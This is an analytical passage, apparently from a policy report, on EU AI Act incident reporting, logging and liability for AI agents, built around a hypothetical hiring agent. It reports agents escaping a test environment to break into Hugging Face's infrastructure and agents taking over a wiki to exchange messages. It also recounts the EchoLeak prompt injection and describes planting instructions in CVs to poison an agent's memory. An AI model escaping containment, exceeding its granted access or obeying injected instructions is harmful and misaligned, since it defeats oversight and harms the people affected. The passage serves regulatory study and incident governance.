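A written agreement requires the two parties to know of each other. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Agents are a clear example. A hiring agent might search a public registry for a tool that verifies foreign diplomas and start using one that the agent's vendor has never heard of.

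Nannini and colleagues conclude that the Act barely regulates the companies behind such tools. These companies are neither model providers nor system providers, and the vendor has no contract with them. Article 72(2) requires the vendor to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, but gives it no way to make those systems' operators cooperate. Recital 88 only encourages tool suppliers to help.

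If a faulty diploma checker leads the vendor's agent to reject qualified applicants from one country, the vendor remains the provider and must report the incident. The vendor may also have broken Article 25(4), which covers tools that a system uses as well as those its maker built in. On a strict reading, a high-risk agent may use only tools covered by an agreement or by the open-source exemption.

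The obvious solution is a closed catalogue of tools whose suppliers have all signed an agreement. This would also help keep the agent within what the vendor assessed, though it would remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Alternatively, the operator of a tool registry could require every listed supplier to accept standard terms on incident assistance. The wording of Article 25(4) neither clearly allows nor rules out an agreement made through an intermediary.

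### The separate channel for model makers

If the model inside the hiring agent is classed as having systemic risk, its maker may have reporting duties under Article 55(1)(c). The provision, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the maker to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission's draft incident guidance excludes this duty, but the Commission published a separate reporting template for it in November 2025.

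The Act sets no fixed number of days, but Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model makers can follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

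This channel doesn't depend on whether the agent is high-risk. However, Article 26(5) requires the employer to inform the provider of the system but doesn't require it to inform the model maker. Whether the model maker hears about the discrimination will often depend on its agreement with the vendor.

### An incident with no outside deployer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself. Hugging Face was not using them, so nobody outside OpenAI had a deployer's duty to report.

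The two duties for high-risk systems wouldn't cover this incident even if they already applied in full, because testing how well a model can hack is not a use listed in Annex III. That leaves Article 55(1)(c), and commentators disagree about whether it applies.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident was probably not reportable, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of models already on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. They also note that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

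The answer may depend on which models took part. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. If a released model was also involved, there is a good argument that OpenAI had to report that model's part in the break-in. If every model was unreleased, the wording better supports Küsters's position.

The Commission has acted without publicly settling the point. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". Virkkunen said the office had requested information about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. The underlying report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), connects the requests to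 the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident involving an Anthropic model, and raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In the reported remarks, Virkkunen did not say that OpenAI had been obliged to file an incident report.

The Commission's comments on two other OpenAI incidents don't resolve the question either. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation it was filed under. In the "RubyGems" case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the company had submitted no formal report. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

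Küsters wants the Commission to specify how companies should report serious incidents that occur during testing, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. The proposal follows aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

### Two ways to divide responsibility

Nannini and colleagues place most of the burden on the agent's provider. They say the provider should make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider should also keep versioned records of the agent's tools, memory and policies, so that it can tell normal variation from drift. They conclude that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it can't trace how the agent's behaviour is changing.

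Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, would assign responsibility according to what each party can see. Model makers would document what they know about how their models interact with other models, and state where they haven't tested this. System providers and deployers, who see the agent in its real setting, would be mainly responsible for testing it there.

The two disagree most over harms that no single company can explain. Nannini and colleagues would keep an untraceable agent off the market. Nugteren argues that companies can't be expected to diagnose failures between several agents on their own. The brief cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and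 were often unsure. The experiment covered failed tasks rather than serious incidents, but its results suggest that a vendor may struggle to establish a causal link within 15 days, even with complete logs.

Nugteren therefore proposes guidance on joint investigations, covering when companies should coordinate, what they should share at a minimum, and what role the AI Office should play when an incident crosses borders. Nugteren also recommends a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to notify authorities of suspected incidents between agents.

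Nannini and colleagues' reading is closer to the current text of the Act. Article 25 assigns the provider's role according to who brands the system, modifies it or changes its purpose, and a company doesn't lose that role because it can't see what its agent is doing. The joint investigations Nugteren proposes could begin under guidance alone, but moving the Article 73 reporting duty to whichever company saw the harm would require an amendment to the Act.

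## Incidents that the provider cannot see

A provider's deadline for reporting an incident probably runs from when it becomes aware of the incident, but the harm usually appears outside the provider's organization. The vendor of a hiring agent may know that the agent ranked 3,000 applicants in March, but it normally doesn't know whom the staffing firm using the agent invited to interview, or which rejected applicants complained. The staffing firm has that information, along with the applicants' files.

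Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. These data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, according to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, so the provider has no clear right to the deployer's records. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to pass on information only "where relevant", and the deployer decides what is relevant. A provider that wants a monthly breakdown of rejections should ask for it in the contract or the instructions for use.

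The deployer also depends on the provider, because it monitors the agent based on instructions the provider wrote. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks those instructions miss. A staffing firm, for example, can't inspect the model inside its hiring agent. Perez compares deployers with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but have their own engineers and flight data and can rely on an independent investigator.

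If the instructions don't tell the firm to compare rejection rates across ethnic groups, it may never do so. Article 26(5) requires deployers to report incidents they have "identified", so a firm that doesn't check has no incident to report. The vendor then has nothing to report either, unless it learns of the incident from an applicant, a journalist or its own data.

### What each party holds after the agent has acted

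Suppose the agent rejects an applicant with an engineering degree from Turkey. The agent sent the application to a model on another company's servers and used an outside service to check whether the degree was valid. The service returned an error, and the agent treated the degree as missing. The recruiter then invited only the highest-ranked applicants. Four organisations each hold part of the record of what happened.

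| Party | What it typically holds | Duty to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Text sent to and from the model, reasoning traces, model version, training records | None, unless it is also the system's provider or deployer |
| Agent vendor | The agent's software and standing instructions, change history, logs of any agent it hosts | Logs under its control, for at least six months |
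| Tool supplier | Requests received, answers returned, errors, the tool's version | None, unless it is also the system's provider or deployer |
| Staffing firm | Permissions and settings, applicant files, what recruiters did with the rankings | Logs under its control, for at least six months |

An investigator would probably need something from each of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training and software), contextual factors (such as a faulty tool or a malicious web page) and "cognitive errors". The last term covers visible failures, such as overlooking or misreading an input, and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind. In the Turkish example, the checker's error is a contextual factor, and the software's failure to flag it is a system factor. Treating an error message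 as proof of a missing degree is a cognitive error, specifically a failure of understanding. The model's reasoning trace might reveal that failure, although such traces don't always match the reasoning that led to the action.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can stay unknown without these records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the agent disclose confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

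### What the logging rules require

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Record-keeping* (2024) requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

For most systems, including hiring agents, the Act gives the purposes of logging but doesn't say which events to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which *Article 12, EU AI Act* lists the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

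Providers must keep logs under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26(6), which Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Each must keep only the logs under its own control. If the provider hosts the agent, the deployer may control very few logs, and if the deployer runs the agent on its own servers, the provider may control none. Neither article makes clear whether a contractual right to demand logs from a supplier counts as control.

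A vendor can't safely rely on the model maker to keep a copy of the exchanges. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the two companies stored nothing unless the law required it. A vendor with such an agreement would have to record the exchanges itself.

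Six months is the minimum retention period, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. If a firm recruits graduates once a year and reviews the results before the next round, it could easily take ten months to discover discrimination, so its retention period should arguably be longer than a year. However, applicants' files contain a lot of personal data, and data protection law can require a shorter period.

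### What a report on a compromised agent would need

The most detailed list of what an agent's records should contain comes from Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Two editorial authors drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry to work out what a report should include when an attacker has compromised an agent. Their list includes:

- the tools available to the agent, and the ones it actually used, with the exact requests and responses;
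- everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory and other data sources;
- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task to whichever agent carried it out, and the identity and permissions used;
- the autonomy that the design allowed, and the autonomy the agent actually had at the time;
- the messages between agents, if several took part.

In the hiring example, the agent's actual autonomy could differ from its designed autonomy. The vendor may have designed the agent so that a recruiter approves each rejection, but the firm's recruiters may have approved hundreds at a time without reading them. A record of the design alone would make the human check look much stronger than it was.

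Pustozerova and colleagues note that Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require logs to include specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. For example, someone might hide instructions in a series of CVs, each of which slightly changes what the agent remembers about good candidates. By the time the firm notices, it may have deleted the logs of the first CVs.

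Article 73 does not cover a compromise that causes none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). If a firm finds instructions planted in a CV before its hiring agent has rejected anyone, the vendor has no serious incident to report. The firm may still have to suspend the agent and give notice under its separate duty to warn of risks, since an attack that arrives in an ordinary CV can probably succeed even when the firm follows the instructions for use.

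The list is expert opinion about security incidents, and the team did not test whether investigators who have these records find causes more often. One contributor, Nannini, also led the compliance guide *AI Agents Under EU Law*, so the two works are not fully independent. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of the agent could also be useful when no attacker is involved, but they do not settle which items should be mandatory.

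### Who caused the harm

The provider and deployer can disagree about an incident even when the logs are complete. Suppose the instructions for use allow the agent to read current applications and require a recruiter to approve every rejection. To save time, the firm also gives the agent access to its archive of past hiring decisions and lets it send rejections without approval. The agent uses the archive to rank applicants, though nobody asked it to. It picks up an old bias against one ethnic group and rejects several hundred applicants from that group within a few weeks.

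Under paragraph 13 of the draft incident guidance, the test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction. The firm can argue that it would not. The firm gave the agent access to old decisions but did not tell it to copy them, so the agent's use of the archive was "unexpected system behaviour", which the European Commission gives as an example of an incident or malfunction in paragraph 12.

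The vendor can reply that, without the extra permissions, the agent could not have read the archive and a recruiter would have had to approve the rejections. It can then rely on paragraph 14, which excludes incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use" and by users' unexpected errors.

Both accounts of the facts are correct, because the harm required both the agent's behaviour and the firm's permissions. But paragraph 13 doesn't require the malfunction to be the only cause, so the firm's mistake doesn't help the vendor under that paragraph, and the vendor's case depends on paragraph 14.

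If paragraph 14 does exclude the case, the firm may have nothing to notify either, because Articles 73 and 26(5) use the same definition of a serious incident. Several hundred people would have lost a chance of a job because of their ethnicity, and neither company would have to file an incident report.

The best reply is that under paragraph 14 the reporting duty still covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Giving an agent too much access is a very predictable mistake, and Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the common problems with agents' tools. If the vendor's instructions prohibit access to the archive, the vendor evidently expected that someone might grant it, so the firm's misuse was foreseeable.

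That reply seems right for this example, especially if the vendor's settings page offers archive access as a simple option. But if every prohibition proved that the misuse was foreseeable, vendors would have to report harm from any use they had warned against, and careful vendors would have the most to report. A better test might also consider how easy the vendor made the misuse and whether the vendor could have blocked it. The Commission gives no examples in paragraph 14, and the statutory definition contains no exclusion for user error, so a court might not accept the exclusion at all.

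The firm has a further reason to keep quiet: a notice about this incident would also reveal its own breach of Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of those who report and the removal of identifying details. They suggest a similar approach for providers under Article 73, although in this example the deployer would need it more.

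### Keeping the evidence intact

The provider's duty to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system works best when the provider controls the whole system.

In the archive example, the firm controls the permissions and would naturally revoke them first. That protects the next applicants but changes the configuration that investigators will want to examine. The ban on altering the system applies to the provider, and probably extends to the firm only if the firm has to act in place of a provider it can't reach. Otherwise the firm must keep its logs and cooperate with the authorities, but neither duty clearly requires it to save a copy of the old settings.

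The model maker may change the system without knowing that an incident has occurred. If it replaces the model with a newer version on 5 March and the vendor learns of the discrimination on 6 March, the vendor has altered nothing, yet nobody can repeat the agent's decisions under the original conditions. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident could require the same model version and runtime environment. The vendor's agreement with the model maker could require it to keep old versions available for a set period and to pause their deletion after an incident.

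An agent can also overwrite evidence as it works. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fully recording any memory the agent can change and storing its context in a tamper-proof form, because manipulated context may disappear once a task ends. Perez notes that abruptly cutting the power may corrupt the logs without recalling messages the agent has already sent. The Act requires overseers to be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but doesn't specify which records must survive.

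A careful firm would therefore export the settings, memory and logs before changing anything. But if the agent is still sending out rejections, the firm should stop it first, even though some evidence may be lost.

### Proposed remedies

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs by default for an initial period, and extend that period if an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. Developers would also keep change logs for each new model version and set up secure access for investigators. The drawbacks are the storage required, the privacy risks and the loss of some customers' zero-retention arrangements. Without a legal requirement, companies would have to adopt these measures voluntarily, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge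 that uncertainty about liability may discourage them from documenting incidents at all. Even with better records, investigators might not be able to determine what caused an incident, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the scattered records as a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt propose that the AI Office or another central body pool key information already collected under the Act. They also want regulators to see how agents behave on an ongoing basis and rely less on occasional reports. Pooling could reveal that five staffing firms had the same problem with one vendor's agent. But it can't supply records that nobody kept, and the three acknowledge that many tool suppliers fall outside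 the Act's main roles.

Their proposal also needs people who can interpret the data. They report that the AI Office had 125 staff across all its units in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 200 to implement the Act. The Office paid senior technical staff about $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000.

Perez would give more weight to what deployers know, through three changes to the Act:

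- **Access to test records.** Deployers could see the provider's documented validation and testing procedures. The staffing firm might then learn that the vendor had never tested the agent with access to past hiring decisions. Vendors may object that this exposes trade secrets, so Perez would adjust access to the recipient's role and add confidentiality safeguards.
- **Simultaneous notice.** Deployers would notify the provider and the authority of a serious incident at the same time. If both notices already have to go out within 24 hours, as the Commission proposes, this saves little time. It would mainly prevent a vendor from talking its customer out of notifying the authority. The authority would probably receive more mistaken reports in return.
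- **A duty to decide.** Credible evidence from a deployer would oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Authorities must already act within seven days of a serious incident report, so the change would matter most for warnings that arrive before any harm. It would also add to the work of authorities that some Member States have yet to appoint.

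Perez also recommends that institutions keep essential records where the agent can't reach them, including offline copies, and test that they can restore those copies. This would protect the evidence from an agent that overwrites its own memory, or from an attacker who controls the agent. A staffing firm would then have to secure a second copy of thousands of people's applications and delete it on time.
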